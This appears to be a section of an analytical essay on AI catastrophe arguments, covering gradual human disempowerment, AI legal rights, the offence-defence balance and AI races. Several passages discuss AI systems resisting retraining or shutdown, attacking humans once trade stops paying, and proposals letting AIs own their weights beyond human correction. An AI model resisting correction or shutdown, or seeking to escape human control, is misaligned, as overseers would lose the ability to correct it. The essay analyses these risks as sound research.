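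An AI could want people to be rich and healthy and still not want them to change its goals. Mohseni considers humans who value the power to correct AI so much that no gain in consumption could make up for losing that power entirely. An AI has to care a good deal about such humans to let them keep it, and it has to care more if they are more likely to use it. Economic growth doesn't remove this requirement, so abundance is a much better reason to expect humans to be comfortable than to expect them to stay in control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Mohseni cites, suggests that one kind of care would protect human control. He argues that a machine will let people overrule it if it aims to satisfy their preferences but is unsure what they are.

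### Legal rights for AI

Humans could try to make peace pay by giving AI systems something to lose. Salib and Goldstein think the law as it stands pushes both sides towards conflict. A developer may legally switch off or retrain any system whose goals don't quite suit it, so a capable AI with different goals has reason to resist, and its resistance gives humans more reason to shut it down. They illustrate the situation with invented payoffs:

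| | AI attacks | AI keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans keep the peace** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to attacking each other. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

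Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 they could get from a surprise attack. Trading is then the best choice for a side that expects the other to trade, but attacking is still best for one that expects an attack, so they still need to trust each other.

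The result also depends on how long both sides expect trade to last. If every trade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, each side can expect only about 3,000 from trading, and attacking is again the better choice. An AI could trade honestly for years, then attack once it had little left to gain from people. Salib and Goldstein recognise that rights might help an AI become powerful enough to do this. They reply that without rights a moderately powerful AI would attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the conflict. They don't think rights make any difference if an AI is so powerful that it neither fears nor needs humans: "We are dead either way." Their proposal could therefore keep the peace during a dangerous period, but it doesn't solve the problem Mohseni describes.

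Giving AI systems legal rights would change who controls them, even if the rights worked perfectly. The argument for low risk usually assumes that people own the AI systems, but under this proposal some systems would own property and work for themselves, and their developers could no longer switch them off or retrain them at will. Humans would keep control mainly by making and enforcing the law. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their activities private, and they suggest banning AI systems from buying weapons or political influence. They take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote, but note that courts enforce the contracts of foreigners who can't vote. They also argue that rights make punishment useful, since a fine wouldn't deter an AI that owns nothing and expects to be shut down anyway.

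Other proposals would restrict human control more. *Against Coercion* (2026) recommends that an AI own its weights (the learned settings that make it what it is) and the computing resources it needs to exist. These rights would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. The paper argues that AI systems would stay loyal to such a contract partly because it would protect them from each other. But if nobody could lawfully alter or switch off an AI without its consent, humans would have given up the power to correct it, and a mistake in its goals might become permanent.

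*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to avoid this by allowing shutdown under due process. It argues that the methods courts use to resolve conflicts between human rights could also work between humans and AI systems. A long hearing would be useless against a system that could copy itself in minutes, so officials would need the power to suspend an AI first and justify it afterwards, as police can arrest a suspect before trial. The chance of being restored after a hearing might also make the AI less inclined to resist. In Saklakov's model, if humans suspended the patient AI with the same 1 per cent probability but made only one suspension in ten permanent, the risk of permanent shutdown would fall to 0.1 per cent. If we ignore the short interruptions, the AI would then attack only if it lost less than 8 periods of reward by taking over, instead of 49. This would work only if the AI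 expected a fair hearing and humans remained strong enough to enforce the verdict.

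## How competition can remove human control without any AI seeking power

Humans could lose control even if every AI system does what its owner asks and none wants power. This is the erosion route in the model with three routes to catastrophe. Unlike attacking, bargaining or hiding strength, it does not require an AI to want anything. Premise 5, that competition does not itself push humans out of decisions, has to exclude this route.

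*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how people could lose control this way. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because none of them could run without people. Voters and customers influence these systems on purpose, but much of people's influence comes from being needed to do the work, pay the taxes and obey the law. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI can do all these things better and more cheaply, the systems could keep running, and even grow, while serving people less and less.

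### What firms, states and ideas have needed people for

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers, a share that has hardly changed in a century. Most of a café's customers have money to buy coffee because some other business needs their work. If AI does that work instead, those customers lose their wages, and businesses have less reason to make what those customers want.

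Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand over decisions as well as tasks to AI systems. A company that insists on close human oversight will act more slowly than one that doesn't, and may lose business to it. Employers also don't have to pay AI systems a minimum wage or contribute to their pensions. People will also respond in advance. Students who expect AI to take over accountancy won't train as accountants, so in ten years there will be fewer good accountants and a stronger case for using AI.

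In the milder outcome, people get richer but their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so food might be very expensive even if entertainment is almost free.

Culture has also depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined everyone who believed it would tend to disappear along with its believers. This put a rough limit on how harmful an idea could be. The limit no longer holds if AI systems can write, pass on and respond to ideas by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues mention a small early case, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes adopted a moody, hostile persona called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training data, and unrelated companies' models can now fall into the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little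 harm, but it is a cultural pattern that survives partly because machines reproduce it easily.

Governments have needed people, most obviously as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Under autocratic rule, South Korea and Taiwan invested in education because they needed skilled workers. Kulveit and colleagues say this helped turn them into democracies two generations later. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders, and full automation would remove this crude check on governments. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, points out that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, and that employees asked to break the law can tell the public.

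Rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue, are already a partial example of governments that don't need their citizens' money. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future government that taxes AI companies with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. This isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Saudi Arabia better illustrates the milder outcome, since many of its citizens live comfortably on oil money but have never elected a national parliament.

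### Why one loss makes the next more likely

People could try to use one of these systems to repair another. If AI takes their jobs, for example, they can vote for a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this could move the problem from the economy to the government. People would then rely on payments from a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If it later cut the payments or postponed an election, they couldn't threaten it by going on strike.

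The same problem arises elsewhere. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Giving voters more control over the government helps less if AI-made content has already shaped what they want. Companies can use their profits to change law and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

Competition can remove human control even if no AI is misaligned or colluding. A manager replaces a department because the software is cheaper, a ministry automates benefit claims because people complain about delays, and a busy voter asks an assistant which party to support. Each system does what its user wanted, so the remedies that the earlier premises rely on, such as AI systems reporting each other's misconduct, would not help because there would be no misconduct to report.

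### Critch's chain of automated companies

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how such a change could continue even if particular people or companies dropped out of it. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and gives the example of a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else.

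In Critch's main story, software firms sell a management assistant that makes businesses more profitable, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they increasingly deal with each other. Mining, construction, power and robotics companies come to supply one another with everything they need, in what he calls a "production web". People get cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so nobody can show a court that the companies have done any harm. By the time people realise that the web isn't serving their long-term interests, they depend on it too much to stop it. In the end the companies use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

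Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business, so stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. The outcome is the same each time, because the pressure to produce more keeps rewarding whoever automates further. If one company were shut down, a competitor would take its customers. Critch therefore thinks that making each AI system safe is valuable but not enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

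The production web is not a pure case of obedient AI, because in Critch's story the companies' real objectives are opaque and training has shaped them to reward productive business practices. Critics of the post objected that if the boards had honest and capable AI advisers, the advisers would tell them where things were heading. Critch replied that each part of the web can be aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it continue, even though the web as a whole is not. This is plausible for a purchasing manager, who sees only good prices, but less so for a board that asks its adviser directly whether humans will still be in charge in 30 years. The story therefore depends on boards not asking or not being able to act on the answer.

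### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reaches a similar conclusion from evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2024). Natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its traits, and spreads faster or slower because of them. AI systems fit this description because developers release many versions, customers prefer some to others, and developers build the next generation from the successful ones. Hendrycks argues that evolution tends to produce selfish behaviour, that selection may be a dominant force in AI development, and that the most influential AI systems will therefore have selfish tendencies that erode human control.

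A selfish trait, in this sense, increases AI's influence at people's expense, whatever the system intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build AIs that are more intelligent but harder for humans to understand. Suppose, too, that two tutoring programs are equally good, but one teaches its users to manage alone and the other makes them rely on it. After a few years, the second program will have most of the remaining subscriptions, even if nobody designed it to create dependence.

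The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, answer that this competition is closer to domestication than to life in the wild. Farmers and dog breeders have chosen docile animals to reproduce. Developers and customers likewise want obedient AI systems, so even ruthless market competition may not favour selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that "go feral", meaning those that reproduce without human help and compete in a truly Darwinian way. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry also objected to the separate argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, because that argument makes contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

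Domestication is a good reply to the claim that competition will produce AIs that grab power for themselves. But it only shows that AI systems will have the traits their buyers choose, and those traits can cause harm. Breeders selected dogs for flat faces, for example, and produced dogs that struggle to breathe. A company may want an AI that obeys the company, wins customers and doesn't wait for permission. Such an AI would be domesticated but would still help to push people out of decisions. Hendrycks's argument requires AI systems to become selfish in some sense, whereas the argument by Kulveit and colleagues requires only competition among the systems' owners, so domestication does little to weaken it.

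### How fast a small advantage adds up

The speed of the change depends on how much human involvement costs. Suppose that firms in which people review the important decisions start with 90 per cent of the economy and grow by 5 per cent a year, while firms without human review grow by 15 per cent. The reviewed firms begin nine times as large as the others. When they are down to 10 per cent of the economy, they are a ninth as large, so the ratio has changed by a factor of 81. If r is the growth rate with review and u the rate without it, this takes

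ln 81 ÷ ln[(1 + u)/(1 + r)] years.

| Growth with human review | Growth without it | Years for reviewed firms to fall from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 925 |
| 5% | 7% | 233 |
| 5% | 15% | 48 |
| 50% | 100% | 15 |

If the reviewed firms grow by 5 per cent a year and the others by 15 per cent, the reviewed firms lose their majority after 24 years. But they still become more than ten times as large over the 48 years, so their owners and staff might see only success. If AI speeds up the whole economy, as in the last row, the shift takes only 15 years.

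Requiring human review at every firm would close the growth gap, because no firm could grow faster by dropping review. The economy would grow more slowly, but people would keep their place in it. A tax could also close the gap. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, taxing away two thirds of what unreviewed firms reinvest would cut their growth from 15 to 5 per cent. But the rule has to cover nearly everyone. If countries with 80 per cent of the world economy adopted it and grew at 5 per cent while the rest grew at 15 per cent, the rest would have half the world economy in about 15 years. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule slows growth, the more companies and countries gain by evading it.

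One objection to Critch was that the gap would be tiny, because people can live well on a very small part of a rich economy. Suppose wealth grows in proportion to how much its owners save. If everyone else saves 99 per cent of their income and you save 95 per cent, you still have about 69 per cent of your original share after the economy has grown 10,000-fold. So supporting people creates almost no competitive disadvantage. But the 5 and 15 per cent in the example represent the loss from consulting people, which could be much larger. Competition therefore threatens human control more than human comfort, because a firm can pay its retired staff out of a small part of its profits, whereas waiting for a person's approval delays everything it does.

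*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses a formal model to show why firms may automate even when it hurts them all. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Replacing one worker saves a firm $20,000 a year, but the worker then spends less, which costs the industry's firms $30,000 in total. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would keep the worker. If ten equal firms share the loss, the firm that replaces the worker loses only $3,000 and comes out $17,000 ahead. If all ten firms replace a worker, each ends up $10,000 worse off.

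The model has one industry, one period and identical firms, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect. But it predicts that the problem is worst in industries with many small competitors and very capable AI, unless people recover their lost income some other way. This complicates the argument for low risk, because spreading power among many owners makes it harder for any one of them to hold back, as well as to take over.

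### Mowshowitz's demand

Mowshowitz thinks people could lose control in this way even if AI systems reliably obeyed their users. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he describes a vicious cycle in which people voluntarily give AI more and more power. He doubts humans would survive long afterwards, and he knows of no good solution.

He argues that anyone who forecasts human survival among competing AGIs must explain why nobody takes the resources that humans own and how humans can live on those resources indefinitely. One possible explanation is that the AGIs care about people, but this care has to last through many rapid rounds of competition in which it puts them at a disadvantage. Another is trade, but people need to keep having something worth buying, and their bargaining power may run out.

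People could also keep everything they own and still be unable to live on it. If human incomes rose tenfold but AI-run businesses bid up the price of farmland a hundredfold, people could afford only a tenth as much land as before.

It is reasonable to ask for this explanation, because it is the hardest part of a forecast of survival. But people who expect the resources to disappear need to explain their forecast too. Humans start out owning the AI systems, running the courts and commanding the armies. A forecaster who expects them to lose all of this without resisting has to say when they would stop being able to object.

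### Owners, voters and honest advisers

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has also studied how AI could help people stage coups, makes this kind of objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI systems replace workers and don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have their AI systems invest it for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, they are so easy to make that competition could drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also decide what to buy, so markets and culture would still follow what people value. Seeing someone ruined by manipulative content would put others off it, and they would copy people who were doing well.

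Kulveit replied that property and taxes both depend on the state, so relying on them means relying on the state to keep serving people. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments would lose their income too. Kulveit also thinks Davidson treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. For example, people with very little money run anonymous political accounts that influence some of the world's richest people. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. That ownership may not help much if the owners are companies competing for attention, as many media companies already do.

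Davidson's best argument is that the leaders in AI are few enough to make a deal to keep control. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps a few dozen people run them. If their AI advisers are truthful, these people will be warned before they lose control, and each will have a strong reason to want a deal. Davidson guesses that if people solve AI alignment, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than a small group taking nearly all of it or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

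One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that leaders might choose to give up control eventually. Someone could agree to let an AI do as it pleases after a hundred years in exchange for being rich and powerful until then, and others would have to accept similar deals to keep up. Asking for advice also takes time, so if AI systems can simulate a board meeting in seconds, a company that waits a week for the real one is at a disadvantage.

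Kulveit also doubts that the people nominally in charge of a state or large company direct it, and he points to things the British government still does in the king's name. But as another commenter pointed out, English kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I after a civil war and drove out James II. If AI took power from today's leaders in the same way, the process would look much more like an ordinary takeover than gradual disempowerment.

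Davidson is probably right that the most powerful people would be the last to lose control, but this only weakly supports a low estimate of catastrophe. If a few dozen people controlled the AI systems and nobody else could ever remove those people from power, premise 1 would have failed instead of premise 5. Most of humanity would have permanently lost its say over the future, which could well count as an existential catastrophe. In the three-route model, Davidson's objection moves some of the probability from erosion to domination by one side.

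He also tried to make the strongest case for the opposing view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and people do better in the short run by using AI systems that don't quite serve their interests. They adopt beliefs that make this seem right, such as that an AI's own projects are as worthwhile as any human's. Some companies still sell truthful AI, but most people dismiss its warnings as an attack on their way of life. The people who listen are more reluctant to use AI, so their share of the economy shrinks.

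### Whether people would notice in time

A slow change gives people time to respond, which Davidson sees as a reason to leave much of the work until later, when we will understand the problem better and have more capable AI to help. Jedlička (2026) goes further in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from the Czech Academy of Sciences, objecting that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and change course.

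Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to take over could cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", well before AI is able to take over. This upheaval might stop gradual disempowerment, but it could also include serious conflict.

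This criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask whether people would notice and resist, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken the resistance. But Jedlička is right that they describe the pressures towards automation in much more detail than the pressures against it. Their account therefore shows how people could lose control, but not that this would probably happen.

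AI could also make resistance stronger. Fisher wants legislatures and courts to use it to oversee far more of what governments and companies do, with people still in charge. If ministers have a thousand AI analysts and members of parliament have none, parliament can't keep up, but it can vote to give its members AI analysts too. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes companies run by AI and owned by humans, likewise describes most of the remedies as political, because humans could still vote and regulate AI.

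Much therefore depends on whether people see the problem while their votes and refusals still matter. Mass unemployment would be hard to miss, and people who had just lost their jobs could still vote. But in the growth example, the reviewed firms prosper throughout, and the first decades might pass without a crisis that moved anyone to act. Fisher and the token-tax paper both conclude that governments should pass the necessary laws early. Waiting, as Davidson advises, could avoid badly designed laws, but if he is wrong about how long people will keep their influence, they won't be able to make up for the delay.

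### What people have handed over so far

The best available figures are for how much work people could delegate to AI, not how much they have delegated. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) covers 433 occupations and 146 countries. It estimates that workers could at least partly delegate to AI agents the work that takes up 35.2 per cent of the world's working time, but could fully delegate only 2.5 per cent. It separately records barriers to delegation, including physical work, lack of trust, lack of access, and the need for someone to be accountable.

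The difference between the two figures suggests that people are still necessary to most work, which is good evidence that the process has not gone far. But some barriers to replacing people are weaker than others. A robot can't replace a nurse until it can lift a patient. Accountability requirements, such as a person's signature, protect human control only while somebody insists on them, and a company can drop them whenever its competitors do.

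The OpenAI figures mentioned earlier show agents completing a growing share of the research tasks that staff give them, but people choose the tasks and judge the results. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites two findings from 2025 that fit the pessimists' account better. Li and colleagues found that competitive pressure makes firms adopt AI faster, and Bastani and Cachon found that effective human oversight gets harder as AI improves. For example, a reviewer who hasn't seen an error for a year may start approving everything.

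There is less evidence about governments. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and promised that it would take over decisions on public contracts to end corruption. Kulveit and colleagues had predicted that AI would appeal to governments partly because AI officials don't take bribes or build up power of their own. But Diella's title doesn't show how much the system decides, and the government can still dismiss it.

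*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines a large set of real conversations with AI assistants for exchanges that could leave people with distorted beliefs, or with judgements and actions that aren't really their own. The potential for this rose over time in conversations on which users had given feedback, but the cause is uncertain, and people who give feedback may not be typical users. The study argues that workers will face competition from teams of humans and AI before they face it from AI alone. If people in the winning teams have let AI distort their judgement, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appear to be doing it.

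### What would count against the thesis

Some versions of the thesis are hard to test. If people can be losing control while the economy grows, elections take place and living standards rise, none of these is evidence against it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the thesis easier to test by separating ordinary delegation from the permanent loss of any realistic way to change the arrangement. On this view, people haven't lost control, however many tasks AI performs, as long as they can take those tasks back.

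The best evidence against the thesis would therefore be successful reversals. Suppose AI does most of the work in some country and pays most of its taxes, and voters there pass a law that costs the largest AI companies a lot of money. If the government enforces the law for years and the companies neither get it repealed nor move elsewhere, this would show that people still have effective control without being economically necessary. A smaller example would be a bank that hands its lending decisions to AI, returns them to staff after a scandal, and keeps its customers. But if regulators found that an automated system was doing harm and couldn't stop it because nobody remembered how to do the work, this would support the thesis.

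Researchers could also check the growth gap directly by following firms in the same industry that require different amounts of human review. If the firms requiring more review grew just as fast over ten years, the pressure behind the argument would be weak, at least in that industry. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure how fast delegation was spreading, but researchers would also need evidence from attempts to reverse it to tell whether people were losing control.

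Norway is a partial counterexample to the comparison with rentier states. It has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. However, it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still taxes workers heavily. Its experience suggests that good institutions can survive a large government income that doesn't depend on citizens, if the institutions come first. Nobody has yet seen whether they can survive when the government also no longer needs its citizens as workers, officials or soldiers.

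## Whether many actors with powerful AI make destruction more likely

Premise 6 is that no single actor or chain of accidents can destroy humanity. It needs its own support, because someone may be able to destroy the world even if nobody can rule it. During the Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could conquer the other, but either could have killed tens of millions of people within hours. Even a country with excellent institutions could not protect its people if somebody abroad released a disease that killed everyone.

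Someone who wants to destroy the world has to succeed only once, whereas someone who wants to rule it has to defeat every rival and then stay in power for years, which gives the others time to join forces. Threats of retaliation may deter a government that wants a country left to govern, but they don't deter a group that expects to die in its own attack. Mutual checks also rely partly on punishment, which is impossible if a catastrophe leaves nobody to carry it out. Adding evenly matched powers could therefore make takeover less likely and destruction more likely.

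### The cost of attack and the cost of defence

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of causing harm with the cost of preventing it. If every extra $1 million that attackers spend forces defenders to spend $10 million to stay as safe as before, the balance strongly favours offence. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, shows how much of the argument about AI depends on this balance. When one person fears that AI will help anyone make a biological weapon and another replies that an AI can make a vaccine, they disagree about whether the technology helps attackers more than defenders.

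The balance between offence and defence can differ between fields, and attackers can choose the field. Suppose defences stop 99.9 per cent of attacks in four fields and 50 per cent in a fifth. On average they stop about 90 per cent, but an attacker who knows the figures will choose the fifth field and succeed half the time. Better defences in the other four would not change that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Evidence that defence has the advantage in computer security would therefore not be enough to establish premise 6.

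The balance between attack and defence can also shift as both sides spend more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws. In both, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding each one. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, the attacker can use about 9. If each finds half, the attacker can use about 25, but if each finds 99 per cent, the attacker can use only about 1. This is encouraging if AI makes both sides far better at searching. But defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, and nobody can fix the human body's weaknesses to disease as quickly as a company can fix a program.

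*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models which side gains more from its next unit of AI. If q is the level of insecurity, a the attacker's AI and d the defender's, the ratio is

R = (∂q/∂a) ÷ (−∂q/∂d).

When R is below 1, an extra unit of defensive AI reduces insecurity by more than an extra unit of offensive AI increases it. In this model, the attacker's AI strengthens attacks and also weakens the defender's AI. The second effect is zero at the start, when there is no defensive AI to weaken, so an early measurement of R would miss it.

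There is some evidence that attackers don't always have the advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents tried to break into each other's computers while keeping their own running. When a defence counted as successful only if the system stayed up, the agents' success rates at attack and defence did not differ significantly. This goes against the common expectation that attackers will win because they need only one flaw and can keep trying, while defenders have to cover everything without interrupting the service.

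These defenders at least had AI as good as the attackers'. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations that lack it, such as those with old software and little money, and points out that defensive AI helps only those who invest in it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends the argument to whole countries. For some dangers, everyone's safety depends on the weakest defender. A poorly protected hospital mostly endangers its own patients, but a disease that escaped from one badly run laboratory could spread everywhere.

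Optimists reply that people have worried about new weapons many times before. Tabarrok cites a graph of death rates in conflict, which shows no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in technology. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons made it much cheaper to destroy a city, but the fear of them may have prevented wars. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares the worry to predictions that the world would collapse when oil ran short. High oil prices encouraged companies to find more oil, and growing danger could likewise encourage spending on defence. This is plausible for frequent, limited attacks such as fraud, but people can't learn from an attack that kills everyone.

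### How risk grows with the number of actors

Suppose each actor has a 0.01 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident, unless defences prevent it. If the actors are independent and there are N of them, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe without defences is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N.

The table also shows what happens if defences stop 99 per cent of attempts. The last column covers the 74 years from 2027 to 2100.

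| Actors | Yearly chance, no defences | Yearly chance, 99% stopped | Chance by 2100, 99% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% | almost 100% |

With 10,000 actors, defences that stop 99 per cent of attempts would reduce the yearly risk to 1 per cent, the same as with 100 actors and no defences. Over the years to 2100, that adds up to a more than even chance of catastrophe. To keep the total risk from 10,000 actors below 1 per cent over the same period, defences would have to stop all but about 1.4 of every 10,000 attempts.

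These figures assume the actors are independent, which could make them too high. If all 10,000 run the same model, and the only danger is a fault that affects every copy at once, the yearly risk is 0.01 per cent rather than 63 per cent. But the failure would be worse, because nobody would have a working system to help deal with it.

Actors also influence each other. A company that sees many competitors may test its systems less carefully, and a government that sees many armed neighbours may put its weapons on higher alert. If an increase from 100 actors to 10,000 also doubled the risk from each one, the total yearly risk without defences would be 86 per cent.

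Some actors are also more dangerous than others. One violent group with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year would add about five times as much risk as 100 careful laboratories with a 0.01 per cent chance each. The risk therefore depends heavily on who gets access last. The early users of an expensive technology are mostly governments and large companies, but once everyone can afford it, so can the few people who want to do as much harm as possible.

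Defences can also fail together. A 99 per cent success rate against familiar attacks does not reliably predict success against the first attack of a new kind, and other attackers may copy a successful method before anyone has a remedy.

### The case for spreading AI widely

More actors can also mean more defenders. Assuming attempts at destruction grow in proportion to the number of actors, a hundredfold increase in actors makes the world safer if it cuts the share of attempts that succeed by more than a hundredfold.

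In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) calls broad access to AI the best way to give defenders the tools to secure their own systems. He would also like AI developers to use each other's systems to check each other's work. He considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, moved to the United States at three, and grew up with family stories about a government that routinely lied to its citizens.

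In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam accepts that a world with many AI systems will have accidents and malicious use. He argues that the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, while more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power. For example, the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people, partly because officials were afraid to tell their superiors how little food there was. Naam therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict access.

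The historical record is less reassuring about extinction than about tyranny, because no one would have survived to describe a technology that killed everyone. One reader also replied to Naam that diversity isn't automatically good, and asked him to imagine a world with many different nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model "by itself" could pose a material risk of extinction. But a model could be harmless by itself and still let a small group do what only a large state could do before. Naam's test doesn't cover this case, which Premise 6 also has to rule out.

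Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for selectively speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software, cleaner indoor air and early detection of epidemics. Equipment that cleans the air slows the spread of a disease whether it came from a bat or a laboratory, so defenders don't need to know in advance who might attack or why. It also gives its owner hardly any power over other people. But some defensive technology can also help attackers, since a program that finds software flaws for companies to fix can find them for thieves too. Buterin was less confident that many AI systems would keep each other in balance. Trying to keep Ethereum decentralised had made him worry that such a balance would be unstable.

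The alternative, central control, has a serious weakness: everything depends on one organisation. If a coup, a theft or a fault in its AI turned that organisation against the public, nobody else would have comparable systems to resist with. Suppose central control has a 5 per cent chance of leading to permanent tyranny, and a world with many AI owners has a 0.1 per cent chance of destruction each year. The world with many owners would reach the same total risk after about 51 years. After that, central control looks better, provided that its risk comes only once. In practice, each new leader could bring a new risk.

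Somebody would also have to establish central control despite everyone else's objections. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that the first developer of AGI would probably have to sabotage rival projects by hacking their software, and then monitor the world to prevent new ones. A weak attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war.

Powerful AI could be held by a few developers, rather than by one or by everybody. Naam says that competition between several developers who keep their models private is much less risky than a monopoly, and that freely downloadable models add a further benefit. Most of the protection against takeover may come from the first few actors of comparable power, while every additional actor adds some risk of destruction. Developers could also give hospitals and power companies defensive tools without giving every customer an unrestricted model. But the best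 downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones, so defenders might get just a short head start.

### Races, stolen models and first strikes

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China could end badly in three ways: a country could lose to its rival, the race could start a war, or humans could lose control of AI altogether.

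A country might start a war because it expected its rival to become unbeatable later. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy a rival's AI programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw its rival's AI improving itself very quickly. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the United States and China could already come into conflict.

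A country could also attack for fear of being attacked first, like Fearon's gunslingers. Suppose it would suffer losses of 100 if its rival struck first, 80 if it struck first itself, and none if neither did. It should then strike only if it thinks its rival is at least 80 per cent likely to attack. If AI reduced the losses from striking first to 30, that threshold would fall to 30 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid, a situation known as first-strike instability.

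AI could create such an advantage by locating an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence nearly perfect. Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat these methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Rendall and colleagues answer that even unjustified fears could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis. Inspectors can't measure an AI system's abilities as easily as they can count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. Governments short of time might also let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with a system called "dead hand", and a weaker state that was falling further behind might want something similar.

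Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* adds that a moderate advantage for attackers may be worse for states than a large one. In its model, states facing a moderate advantage spend heavily on deterrence, and the wars that still happen are large. When attackers have a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and less damaging. However, a short war could be the worst of all if the weapons can kill everyone.

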